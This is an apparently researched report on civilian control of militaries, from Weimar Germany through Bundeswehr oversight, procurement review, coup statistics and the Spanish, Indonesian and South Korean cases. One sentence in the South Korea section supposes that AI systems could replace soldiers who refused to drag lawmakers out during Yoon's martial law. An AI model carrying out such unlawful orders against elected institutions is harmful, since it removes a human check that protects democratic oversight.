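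When Müller's coalition broke up over unemployment insurance in March 1930, Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning, whom Schleicher had favoured, to govern without a majority. The legal basis was a combination of powers that the constitution's drafters had meant for emergencies. The president could issue decrees under Article 48, and the Reichstag could annul them, but the president could also dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the deputies annulled a decree and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. The president's orders still needed the chancellor's countersignature, but the chancellor now owed his job to the president.

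Schleicher's influence reached its height in 1932. In May he helped to force out Groener, his minister and patron, by telling him that the army had lost confidence in him. He then became defence minister under a new chancellor, Franz von Papen. On 20 July Papen used Article 48 to depose the Social Democratic-led government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived, and take over its police. The army enforced a state of emergency in Berlin. A general strike had defeated a coup in 1920, but with more than five million people out of work, the unions did not think they could repeat that success.

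In early December Schleicher used a staff study to bring down Papen as well. One of his officers, Eugen Ott, reported to the cabinet on a war game in which the army could not suppress the Nazis and Communists together while also guarding the eastern border. The ministers abandoned Papen, and Schleicher became chancellor. Ott's conclusion may well have been honest, but the army had still decided who governed by telling civilians what it could not do, without disobeying any order.

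Schleicher lasted less than two months as chancellor. He failed to split the Nazis or win over the trade unions, then asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag without holding prompt elections. Hindenburg refused, and appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Shortly before appointing Hitler, Hindenburg had made General Werner von Blomberg defence minister on his own initiative, although the constitution required the chancellor's recommendation.

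On 30 June 1934 Hitler's men shot Schleicher and his wife at home, and the army's leadership accepted it. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Blomberg had every soldier swear unconditional obedience to Hitler by name, whereas soldiers in the republic's early years had sworn an oath to the constitution. Germany now had civilian control of its army in the narrowest sense, since a civilian gave the orders and the generals obeyed.

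### The army, the president and the parties

In *Kurt von Schleicher*, Bitter (2013) argues that General Schleicher "bears key responsibility" for the republic's collapse, even though he wanted neither a Nazi dictatorship nor Hitler's rise. Bitter, himself a German air force officer, traces Schleicher's errors to an upbringing in the imperial officer corps that left him unable to understand parliamentary politics. I find the portrait convincing but the share of blame a little high, since a study of one general tends to emphasise his importance.

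The events of January 1933 are the best evidence against an explanation centred on the army. Schleicher was both chancellor and defence minister, and held more military and political power than any German officer had since the war, yet he could not persuade Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag. Brüning's appointment, the dissolution of 1930, the seizure of Prussia and Hitler's chancellorship all needed the president's signature, and Hindenburg could have refused it each time, as he refused Schleicher. But Hindenburg was a field marshal whose authority originally came from the army, so the army's influence and the president's power are not fully separate causes.

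The parties were responsible in a different way. The Reichstag's powers over ministers and money worked only if a majority wanted to use them. In 1926 there was a majority to bring down a government but none to reform the army, and in 1930 the last coalition with a majority broke up over a social insurance contribution. Millions of people then voted for the Nazis and Communists during a depression that the generals had not caused. Together the two parties won 319 of the 608 seats in July 1932 and 296 of 584 in November. Budget committees could not have supervised the army on behalf of a parliament in which most members wanted to abolish the republic.

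I would blame Hindenburg first, for decisions he could have made differently, and the army second. The army did not overthrow the republic, and arguably saved it in 1923. But after 1920 no republican minister could be confident that troops would defend an elected government against the right. Prussia's ministers had to consider this in July 1932, when they chose to go to court rather than resist with their own large police force.

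## What did West Germany change, and how well have the reforms held?

West Germany had no army for its first six years. When it began to build one, the Bundeswehr, in 1955, nearly every experienced officer it could hire had served Hitler. In March 1956 the government amended the constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, with the votes of Social Democrats who had opposed rearmament and obtained strong parliamentary controls in return. The Bundestag, the elected parliament, attributes the form of these controls to the country's history, and each of the main reforms addresses a fault of the Weimar system.

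| Reform | Power it gives | Weimar fault it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 65a | The defence minister commands the forces in peacetime | The president was supreme commander, and generals dealt with him directly |
| Article 45a | The defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry | Deputies who investigated secret rearmament exposed it to the Allies |
| Article 45b | A parliamentary commissioner protects soldiers' rights and assists the Bundestag | Parliament learned little from inside the army |
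| Article 87a | The budget must show the forces' size and structure | Black funds paid for hidden units |
| Screening board, 1955–57 | Independent members could veto candidates for colonel and above | Officers chose their own successors |
| *Innere Führung* | Soldiers keep most civil rights and must refuse criminal orders | The army stood apart from the republic |

### Command, inquiry and the budget

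Article 65a of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (the Bundestag's official English translation) gives command of the armed forces to the defence minister. If the country is attacked, command passes to the chancellor. The federal president still appoints officers but cannot give them orders, so a general who dislikes the minister's policy cannot turn to a second superior the way Schleicher could turn to President Hindenburg.

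Parliament has less power to remove a minister than it had under Weimar. The Reichstag could force out a single minister, whereas the Bundestag can only replace the chancellor, and must elect a successor in the same vote. These rules stop a majority that agrees only on opposing the government from bringing it down, as happened in December 1926. They also mean a defence minister can survive a lot of criticism as long as the chancellor wants to keep them.

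Article 45a partly makes up for this. A quarter of the defence committee's members can force it to open an inquiry, and it may take evidence in secret. A deputy can therefore investigate a military secret without revealing it to a foreign government. No other committee may hold an inquiry into defence.

The committee used this power after a German colonel near Kunduz in Afghanistan called in an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers in September 2009. The strike killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians. Before the inquiry began, the newspaper *Bild* revealed that the ministry had held back a report on civilian deaths, and the minister responsible and the Bundeswehr's most senior officer lost their posts as a result. A later inquiry examined the ministry's spending on consultants. Its members wanted the official phone of the former minister Ursula von der Leyen as evidence,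 but found that officials had wiped it.

The minority's right to an inquiry also depends on how the opposition is divided. After the 2025 election, neither the far-right AfD alone nor the Greens and the Left together held a quarter of the Bundestag's seats. Committee seats follow party strength, so an opposition inquiry probably needs either cooperation between parties that refuse to work together or help from the governing coalition.

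Article 87a requires the budget to show how many soldiers there are and how the forces are organised, which makes another hidden force like the Black Reichswehr unconstitutional. The article does not cover individual contracts, which the budget committee reviews under a separate practice.

### Screening the first generals

The Bundestag set up the screening board by law in July 1955. It had 38 members, among them former officers and survivors of the resistance to Hitler, and the government could not appoint anyone at the rank of colonel or above without the board's approval. The board examined between 550 and 600 candidates, depending on the count. It rejected about fifty, and around thirty more withdrew. Those rejected included several colonels who were already working in the government's own planning office, which suggests that the board was independent in practice.

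The board rejected about one in eleven candidates, which looks low for a generation of officers who had fought in Hitler's wars, though the prospect of screening may have kept the worst candidates from applying. The board had no say over individual appointments below colonel, and it dissolved in 1957. At the end of the 1950s, more than four-fifths of the Bundeswehr's officers had been officers in the earlier German forces. Screening kept some unsuitable men out of the top posts but could not by itself change the beliefs of the other officers.

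### The citizen in uniform

*Innere Führung* was meant to change what soldiers believed. The term literally means "inner leadership", though the Bundeswehr now translates it as "leadership development and civic education". Its main author, the former general staff officer Wolf Graf von Baudissin, wanted the soldier to remain a "citizen in uniform" who keeps every civil right compatible with military service. Bundeswehr soldiers can vote, join parties and stand for election, whereas soldiers of the Weimar Republic could not vote, a ban meant to keep the army out of politics. This approach is much closer to Janowitz's position in the older American debate than to Huntington's.

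The 1956 law on soldiers' legal status turned part of the doctrine into duties. Superiors may give orders only for official purposes and within the law. A soldier may ignore an order that violates human dignity, and must refuse one if carrying it out would be a crime. A soldier who obeys a criminal order is guilty if they recognised the crime or it was obvious in the circumstances.

The courts have also taken a soldier's conscience seriously. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue with a military software project because he feared it would support the Iraq war, which he thought illegal. A disciplinary court demoted him. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the demotion and held that his freedom of conscience protected him. This protection weakens civilian control, because civilian leaders can't always count on soldiers to carry out decisions the soldiers think are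 wrong. West Germany's founders accepted this because they had seen the Wehrmacht carry out criminal orders.

Many officers disliked the doctrine. In 1969 General Hellmut Grashey, the army's deputy chief, called it a mask that the army could now take off. But officers who opposed the minister behaved very differently from Seeckt. In 1966 the inspector general, Heinz Trettner, resigned because the ministry had allowed trade unions to recruit in barracks, and the unions kept their access.

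### How a complaint reaches the commissioner

Soldiers can complain to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, an officer of the Bundestag, without going through their superiors. The Bundestag elects the commissioner by secret ballot for a five-year term, and the office is part of parliament's administration and budget. Henning Otte, who became commissioner in 2025 after twenty years on the defence committee, describes the procedure in his *Annual Report 2025 (67th Report)* (2026).

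A soldier writes to the commissioner individually and under their own name. The commissioner's office then normally asks the unit or the ministry for a statement. The responsible superior investigates, though nobody accused in the complaint may do so, and sends the commissioner the findings, interview records and any disciplinary orders. If this is not enough, the commissioner can demand files from any part of the ministry or the forces, hear witnesses, and visit any unit without warning. Only the minister or the minister's permanent deputy can refuse, for compelling reasons of secrecy, and the ministry must then defend the refusal before the defence committee, whereas Lohmann's superiors never had to justify their secrecy to parliament.

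The commissioner can ask the office concerned to settle the matter, pass the case to a prosecutor or disciplinary authority, and report to the Bundestag at any time, but cannot give orders or punish anyone. In terms of the obedience condition, the commissioner makes detection more likely and leaves punishment to others. Most outcomes are modest. In one case, two soldiers bound for Lithuania chose a relocation allowance and changed their minds before they left. The responsible agency refused to switch them to a different allowance, and the ministry eventually overruled it.

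Superiors are not allowed to penalise a soldier for complaining, and a superior who uses threats or promises to suppress a complaint may be committing a crime. Soldiers still fear reprisal. In one basic training company that Otte describes, recruits beat other recruits and wrote the word "rat" on the forehead of one they suspected of talking to another platoon. The Bundeswehr dismissed eleven of the accused and referred twelve cases to prosecutors.

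The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces recorded 4,254 cases in 2025. Of these, 2,819 were personal petitions from soldiers and their families, 913 came from incident reports that the ministry has to forward, and 83 followed visits to the troops. The office therefore learns of problems mostly through complaints and reports, and only occasionally through visits. There were 23.3 cases per thousand active soldiers, compared with 13.5 in 1959, the first year on record. The rise could mean worse conditions or greater trust in the office, and we can't tell which from these figures.

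Most of the files concern ordinary grievances. Of the 6,960 issues that the staff logged in these cases, 2,924 concerned the personnel matters of active soldiers, such as promotion and pay. Handling these grievances may help oversight, because soldiers who have seen the office sort out a travel allowance are probably more willing to report a crime to it.

The procedure works least well for secret units. The office does not process anonymous petitions, of which it received 87 in 2025. Soldiers also may not include material classified as confidential or higher in a petition. They can only mention that they have more to tell, or contact the office and report it under the security rules. The army also does most of the investigating itself, so a commander who wants to protect the unit can influence the findings before the commissioner reads them.

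German politicians often call the commissioner "the Bundeswehr's advocate" (DW, 2026). Otte describes himself as a spokesperson for the troops, and in his report he calls for more personnel, faster procurement and, if too few people volunteer, a return to conscription. The founders created the office to protect parliament and the individual soldier from the army, but Otte now spends much of his time asking parliament to do more for the army. This does not amount to capture, and he is severe about extremism and bureaucracy.

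### Two early tests

The *Spiegel* affair of 1962 tested how the new state would treat people who published military information. In October the news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on a NATO exercise and concluded that the Bundeswehr was only partly ready to defend the country. Police occupied its offices and arrested its publisher, Rudolf Augstein, and several colleagues on suspicion of treason. Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister, helped arrange the arrest of the article's main writer, Conrad Ahlers, who was on holiday in Spain, and then misled the Bundestag about his part in it.

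Students and newspapers protested, deputies questioned the government for days, and the Free Democrats pulled their ministers out of the coalition. Strauss had to leave the government. Augstein spent 103 days in custody, but in 1965 the Federal Court of Justice declined to put him and Ahlers on trial. Ossietzky had gone to prison for a comparable article thirty years earlier, and no minister had lost his post over it.

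The press, the public and a coalition partner with its own voters stopped the minister. The military articles had little to do with it, because the generals obeyed throughout and the abuse came from the civilian whom Article 65a had put in charge. A constitution that gives command to one minister therefore needs strong checks on the minister as well as on the army.

Hellmuth Heye, a former vice-admiral and Christian Democrat deputy, became commissioner in 1961. In the summer of 1963 a recruit in a paratroop training company at Nagold died after a forced march in the heat, and investigators found widespread abuse there. Heye thought the Bundestag paid too little attention to his official reports, so in June 1964 he published a series in the illustrated magazine *Quick* warning of an unmistakable trend towards a state within the state.

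Politicians and officers attacked Heye for taking the matter to a popular magazine, and he resigned in November. His warning was probably too strong. The Bundeswehr had no foreign policy of its own and no black fund, and nearly all its combat units were assigned to NATO command in case of war. His claim that many officers had not accepted *Innere Führung* was better founded, as Grashey's speech later confirmed. Heye had all the access the law could give him, but like any overseer who can only report, he depended on parliament to read his reports.

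### Extremism in the special forces

The Kommando Spezialkräfte, or KSK, is a secretive army unit that frees hostages and hunts wanted men. By 2020 it had the worst far-right extremism problem in the Bundeswehr. Soldiers had reportedly given Hitler salutes at an officer's farewell party in 2017. In May 2020 police found weapons, ammunition and about two kilograms of explosive at the home of a KSK sergeant in Saxony. The unit could not account for tens of thousands of rounds of ammunition and 62 kilograms of explosive, although bad bookkeeping may explain some of the shortfall.

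On 1 July 2020 the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, disbanded one of the KSK's combat companies, suspended the unit's international exercises and set out about sixty reforms. She blamed a "toxic leadership culture" and said part of the unit had made itself independent. A year later she decided the unit had reformed enough to be kept.

The control system eventually worked, since a civilian minister broke up an elite KSK company and the army complied. But the warning signs had been public for three years. An officer in military counter-intelligence, the service responsible for finding extremists, had passed information about the investigation to a member of the KSK. The commander had let soldiers hand back missing ammunition without punishment. A captain in the unit finally wrote directly to the minister because, he argued, superiors had tolerated or ignored extremist conduct.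 Secrecy, pride and the soldiers' dependence on one another meant that complaints seldom left the KSK.

Extremism persists in the wider force. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces counted 304 reported incidents with an extremist link in 2025. The main reporting category had 275, up from 252 in 2024 and 177 in 2023. The Bundeswehr dismissed 64 soldiers without notice during their first four years of service. It dismissed another 13 under a December 2023 provision that allows removal after four years, up from 4 the year before.

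Punishment for misconduct remains uncertain. The personnel office decided that it could not dismiss a corporal who had greeted colleagues with "Heil Hitler" on Hitler's birthday, because he had not seriously pursued activities against the constitution. Disciplinary proceedings in that case were still open at the end of 2025. In sexual misconduct cases, military courts have imposed lighter penalties because the proceedings had taken too long.

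Otte also cites a Bundeswehr study in which 0.4 per cent of soldiers consistently held far-right views, compared with 5.4 per cent of the general public, and concludes that the zero-tolerance policy is working. A single survey cannot establish that, because soldiers know which answers their employer wants, even in an anonymous questionnaire, and the army may attract fewer extremists than people suppose. Only 37.1 per cent of the soldiers in the study thought the Bundeswehr was already doing enough against extremism.

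### Parliament's consent to deployments

The Basic Law, as amended in 1956, did not make clear whether troops could be sent abroad, because nobody planned to send them. In the early 1990s Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government sent German forces to missions over Bosnia, in the Adriatic and in Somalia. The Social Democrats took the matter to the Constitutional Court, as did the Free Democrats, who were part of Kohl's government.

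On 12 July 1994 the court ruled that Germany could take part in such missions, but that the government needed the Bundestag's consent to any armed deployment, normally in advance. The court inferred this requirement, which no article states explicitly, from the military articles as a whole and from German constitutional practice since 1918. It described the Bundeswehr as a "parliamentary army". The government may act alone when danger is imminent, but must then seek consent at once and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag refuses.

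A law of March 2005 set out how the Bundestag approves military missions. The government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. Minor missions count as approved unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members ask for a debate within seven days.

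The government has considerable power in this arrangement. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on sending troops against al-Qaeda with a vote of confidence in himself, and won with two more votes than he needed. In the three decades after the ruling, the Bundestag did not reject a single request. This seems to be because ministers only requested what they could get, rather than because consent was a formality. Governments wrote troop ceilings and geographical limits into the mandates to win over doubtful deputies.

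Allies complained that these limits made German troops less useful in Afghanistan, and that Germany might withdraw its crews from shared units such as NATO's radar aircraft when they were needed most. In response, a commission led by the former defence minister Volker Rühe proposed modest changes in 2015, but the Bundestag never enacted them. The objection is weaker when an ally is attacked, because the government can order troops into action first and ask the Bundestag for consent afterwards.

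The consent rule also covers less of what the Bundeswehr now does. According to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, 977 soldiers were on nine mandated missions at the end of 2025, about half of one per cent of the force. Just under 30,000 others had standby duties, standing operational tasks and similar commitments outside those mandates. They included the soldiers in Lithuania, where Germany is building a brigade of at least 4,800 to defend NATO's eastern flank. Stationing troops in an allied country does not count as an armed deployment until they are likely to fight. This major commitment therefore does not require the Bundestag's consent, although deputies control its funding.

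### Does parliamentary control slow rearmament?

The sharpest dispute today is about money. The Bundestag's budget committee must approve any contract worth more than 25 million euros before the defence ministry signs it. The finance ministry submits each contract, and committee members from different parties report on it. For an order of 115 mobile field kitchens, the committee agenda *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung* lists a rapporteur from the governing Christian Democrats and co-rapporteurs from four other parties, three of them in opposition. The papers are restricted, so opposition deputies see details of arms purchases that the public does not.

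Critics say the review delays urgently needed weapons, and that the threshold, which goes back to a limit of 50 million marks in the 1980s, now covers routine purchases. Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025) reported that Annette Lehnigk-Emden, head of the procurement agency, reopened the argument in August 2025. Each submission takes up officials' time in two ministries, and a contract that misses a sitting must wait for the next one.

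The numbers give the critics limited support. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a trade newsletter's running record, cites a ministry count of 103 submissions in 2025 worth more than 83.5 billion euros. Defence Industry Europe's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects* reports that the committee approved all 30 in one round. At that pace, the committee is unlikely to be the main bottleneck.

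Most recorded delays have other causes. Großwald describes late air-defence vehicles and a frigate programme that the government cancelled in June 2026 after its expected cost rose from 10 billion to nearly 18 billion euros. Henning Otte, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, reports that soldiers at a base in Lithuania waited from 2021 until 2025 for air conditioning, and that a Berlin barracks has needed a new mess hall since 2008. He blames slow building authorities, the ministry's own rules, and command structures that are too large and complicated.

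The review sometimes saves money or at least gets a plan re-examined. In February 2026 committee members stopped a plan to pay Rheinmetall and MBDA 462 million euros to develop a 60-kilowatt laser weapon. junge Welt's *Industrie verteilt »fröhlich die Pfründe«* (2026) reports that the Netherlands had bought a 100-kilowatt demonstrator for 190 million euros. Buying a demonstrator is not the same as developing one, but the ministry still needed to explain the difference in price. In April the committee paused an order for tank containers after the unit price had more than doubled.

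The Bundestag's budget committee has also begun to attach conditions to its approvals. When it agreed to buy combat drones in February, it capped the contracts at 1 billion euros each and required its further approval for anything above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Such conditions are useful because framework contracts let a ministry get approval for a small first order and later place much larger ones.

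A more serious criticism is that the review may be too shallow. On 8 July 2026 the committee approved 16 items worth over 9.5 billion euros in one sitting. One of them was a 6.3-billion-euro order for four frigates, which it had taken off the agenda the weekend before because coalition members doubted that the ships could hunt submarines. The committee attached conditions on costs, reporting and the delivery date, but it is hard to see how deputies could have resolved such a technical doubt in a few days.

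In September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, proposed abolishing the submissions and involving parliament earlier, as *Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026) reports. In exchange, he wants a parliamentary body to oversee planning. *Bessere Rüstungskontrolle* (2026), an article in the reservists' magazine *loyal*, found the parties surprisingly close on how to improve control of arms projects.

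The idea has merit, because a committee that sees a project only when the contract is ready can do little except approve, delay or refuse it. But deputies can't get involved earlier without a plan to examine. Deutschlandfunk's *Röwekamp* (2026) reports that in April Röwekamp himself complained that the ministry still had no overall procurement plan. If the Bundestag gave up the contract review before it had such a plan, it would lose a power it already uses in return for a promise of earlier involvement. The review continues for now, and CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026) lists seven new submissions for the sitting of 4 November.

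### The rearmament laws of 2025 and 2026

The largest change came in March 2025, when the Bundestag amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above one per cent of national output from the limit on government borrowing. Deputies still vote on every defence budget, but they no longer have to cut other spending or raise taxes to pay for it, which weakens one ordinary reason for questioning military expenses. The defence ministry's core budget for 2027 is 109.75 billion euros. In November 2026 the budget committee reallocated money within it but left the total as the government had proposed, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026).

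Other measures have given officials more freedom to buy. In July 2025 the cabinet used an administrative regulation, which needed no vote in parliament, to raise the contract values below which the Bundeswehr can use simpler tendering procedures. In January 2026 the coalition amended a separate bill to speed up planning and procurement (Bundestag, *Änderungsantrag der Fraktionen der CDU/CSU und SPD*, 2026). That bill also left the budget committee's 25-million-euro threshold in place.

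The military service law that took effect in January 2026 keeps service voluntary for now, and the government needs a further vote of the Bundestag to make it compulsory. From 2027 the defence ministry must report every six months on whether it is finding enough recruits, so deputies will have regular figures to inform that decision.

According to Großwald, the same law also revived a rule requiring about nine million men aged 17 to 45 to get approval before long stays abroad. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, suspended the requirement by directive in April, but it remains in the statute. A later minister could presumably reinstate it by directive, without asking the Bundestag.

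A bill on the reserve would go further by letting the state compel some reserve service even when the country is neither under attack nor in a formal state of tension. The Bundestag gave it a first reading in October 2026 but had not set a date for the second as of early November.

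## Which controls on armed forces have worked in other countries?

West Germany built its army from nothing, under allied supervision and inside NATO. Most governments that want civilian control already have an army, which may be strong enough to overthrow them. Statistics on coups cover many such countries, but they measure only the most extreme failure of control. The histories of Spain, Indonesia and South Korea show more of how the controls operate, though three countries are too few to support a general rule.

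### Counting coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists and checked the 1,259 alleged coups against newspapers and other records. They found that 450, just over a third, met their definition. Many of the others were rumoured plots or rebel offensives, and for 171 they found no evidence that anything had happened.

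Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became rarer, although 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. They still update their list. They provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

About half of coup attempts succeed, but that does not mean a typical government would have an even chance of surviving one, because officers who fail may face a firing squad and so mostly try when they expect to win. The study *coups and regimes* builds its statistical model on this idea, treating the expected outcome as critical to whether anyone attempts a coup.

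### Setting armed bodies against one another

Many rulers try to protect themselves by counterbalancing, which means keeping presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command. In her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin tested whether this works. She explains in *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) that she compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources. Earlier studies had often looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, but she also included those who fell.

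In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that counterbalancing the army with separate forces makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed, but her results for the number of attempts were sharply different. She examined sixteen attempts in detail, twelve of them failures, to find out why counterbalancing reduces the chance of success. Separate forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate, but their resistance to the coup mattered more. Members of a presidential guard expect a new military government to disband or demote them, so they have a reason to fight for the existing government.

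Counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts, however, and the risk of an attempt is higher in the year after a new force is created, probably because the army resents a rival. The type of force seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant relationship with it. Counterbalancing also makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. Gutmann, a scholar at the University of Hamburg, writes that his own research also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

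The main difficulty with all such studies is that rulers choose their controls in response to danger, so a control can appear to cause the danger that prompted it. Suppose 100 endangered governments each have a 20 per cent chance of facing a coup attempt in a given year, and 100 secure ones each have a 2 per cent chance. Eighty of the endangered governments and twenty of the secure ones create a new guard, which has no effect. The 100 governments with a guard will face 16.4 attempts on average (80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.02), and the 100 without one will face 5.6, so the guard will appear to have nearly tripled the risk.

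De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out this explanation for the rise in attempts. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster argue in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* that rulers also copy the policies of states with similar coup histories, which is a further complication. The finding about success is better supported, because the case studies show guards and police resisting coups. But a ruler who can build a loyal guard may also have other strengths that help to defeat a coup.

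The statistics also leave out much of what matters in a settled democracy. De Bruin limited her argument to traditional military coups in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 candidate cases because they involved a leader seizing extra power for himself. Their definition also leaves out cases where an army settles policy by telling ministers what it cannot do, as the Reichswehr did in December 1932.

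### Three armies compared

| Question | Spain by the late 1980s | Indonesia after its 2004 army law | South Korea in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands? | The prime minister and a civilian defence minister, with the king as ceremonial commander | The president directly, while the defence minister handles policy and budgets | The president, through the defence minister |
| Who pays? | Parliament | Parliament, though army businesses had long covered much of the cost | Parliament |
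| Who promotes? | The government | The president chooses the commander with parliament's consent, and the army has great influence over other posts | The president |
| Who judges soldiers? | Military courts with narrow powers, under the civilian Supreme Court | Military courts, even for most ordinary crimes | Military courts first, then civilian courts on appeal |

### Spain: control after a failed coup

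When Francisco Franco died in 1975, Spanish officers had spent nearly four decades defending his dictatorship, and the army, navy and air force each had its own ministry. Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez merged the ministries in 1977 and put a civilian in charge of the new ministry in 1979. The constitution of 1978 made the government responsible for defence and confined military courts to military matters, but it left supreme command formally with King Juan Carlos.

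Spain was slower to change how it punished disloyal officers. In November 1978 the authorities discovered a plot to seize the cabinet. A military court sentenced Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel in the Civil Guard, to about seven months for his part, and he continued his career afterwards. On 23 February 1981 he led some 200 civil guards into the lower house of parliament and held the deputies at gunpoint, while General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The king telephoned senior commanders and then condemned the coup on television, and the plotters gave up the next day.

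The king's formal powers only partly explain why the generals obeyed him. Franco had chosen him as successor, and many officers who disliked the new democracy were still personally loyal to the king. Spain's democracy therefore survived thanks to the same kind of personal loyalty that German officers had given President Hindenburg, and Spain was lucky that the king used it to protect parliament.

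The government then made the threat of punishment much more credible. A military court sentenced Tejero and Milans del Bosch to thirty years but gave General Alfonso Armada, another leading plotter, only six. The government appealed to the civilian Supreme Court, which raised Armada's sentence to thirty years in 1983. A 1984 law placed the chiefs of staff clearly under the defence minister, Narcís Serra, and a 1989 law gave merit more weight relative to seniority in promotions. No later coup plot was carried out.

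Spain is probably the best example of a country that brought an existing army under firm civilian control. It is hard to tell which measure helped most, because Spain also joined NATO in 1982 and the European Community in 1986, and the failed coup of 1981 had discredited the officers most hostile to reform.

### Indonesia: reform at the army's pace

General Suharto ruled Indonesia for three decades under a doctrine called *dwifungsi*, or dual function, which gave the army a political role as well as a military one. Officers sat in parliament and governed provinces. After Suharto resigned in May 1998, senior officers designed much of the reform themselves. They stopped supporting his party, accepted a separate police force and gave up their last seats in parliament in 2004. But they kept the territorial commands, a network of army posts that runs alongside the civil administration down to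 the villages and gives officers local influence and income.

President Abdurrahman Wahid tried to reform the military faster. He appointed a civilian defence minister, forced General Wiranto, the former armed forces commander, out of the cabinet in 2000, and gave a reformist general, Agus Wirahadikusumah, command of the army's strategic reserve. Other senior officers objected, and Agus lost the post within months. In July 2001 Wahid, facing impeachment, declared parliament suspended. The army refused to enforce the order, and the national assembly removed him the same day.

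The army was right to refuse, but its refusal also showed later presidents how much they needed the generals. A 2004 law gave the government five years to take over the army's businesses, but the takeover was slow and incomplete. Control of the budget gives parliament less power over an army that can earn its own money, as the Reichstag found with the German navy's secret funds. Punishment has been an even weaker control. A special court tried eighteen people, most of them officers and officials, over the 1999 violence in East Timor. It convicted six, but higher courts had overturned every conviction by 2008.

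In March 2025 Indonesia's parliament increased the number of civilian agencies in which serving officers may hold posts. The president, Prabowo Subianto, is a former general and was once Suharto's son-in-law. The army has not seized power since 1998, so Indonesia does well when judged by coups alone. But the army gave up the political privileges it needed least and kept much of what made it independent.

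### South Korea: an unlawful order from an elected president

South Korea had two military rulers, Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan, before it became a democracy in 1987. In 1993 President Kim Young-sam removed from their posts the members of Hanahoe, a secret society of officers who had promoted one another under Chun. In 2024 the threat to democracy came from a civilian, President Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly.

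President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, accusing the liberal opponents who controlled the legislature of paralysing the state. The constitution required the cabinet to deliberate first. Yoon called eleven members to his office, and several testified that he only told them what he had decided. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he failed to call nine others or told them too late. The Supreme Court later concluded that a cabinet meeting could not have constrained him, according to *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* (Korea JoongAng Daily).

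South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of all members of parliament demands it. After President Yoon declared martial law, soldiers and police surrounded the parliament building, but enough lawmakers got past them to hold a vote, and all 190 who were present voted against the decree. Reuters' *South Korea's Supreme Court orders retrial for ex-PM Han* reports that martial law lasted about six hours. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he did not do so. The vote therefore depended on soldiers' reluctance to use force, a safeguard that might be missing if a leader could rely on AI systems instead.

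Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December. He then used the presidential security service to resist arrest, before the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. His use of the service shows another danger of counterbalancing, because a guard that protects an elected leader from the army can also protect him from the police.

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction* reports that the judge found he had conspired with his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to send troops to parliament. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and obstructing his arrest. An appeals court is due to rule on the life sentence on 26 January 2027, according to News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier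 Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026).

The case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, is less settled. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his fifteen-year sentence and sent the case back to the appeals court. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the judges held, by nine votes to three, that prosecutors had not proved he called ministers together to help Yoon. They left other findings against him in place, including that he had discussed cutting off power and water to critical media. Courts that punish a former leader also need protection from his successors. The ruling party called the decision a "judicial insurrection", and some of its leaders threatened to impeach the chief justice.

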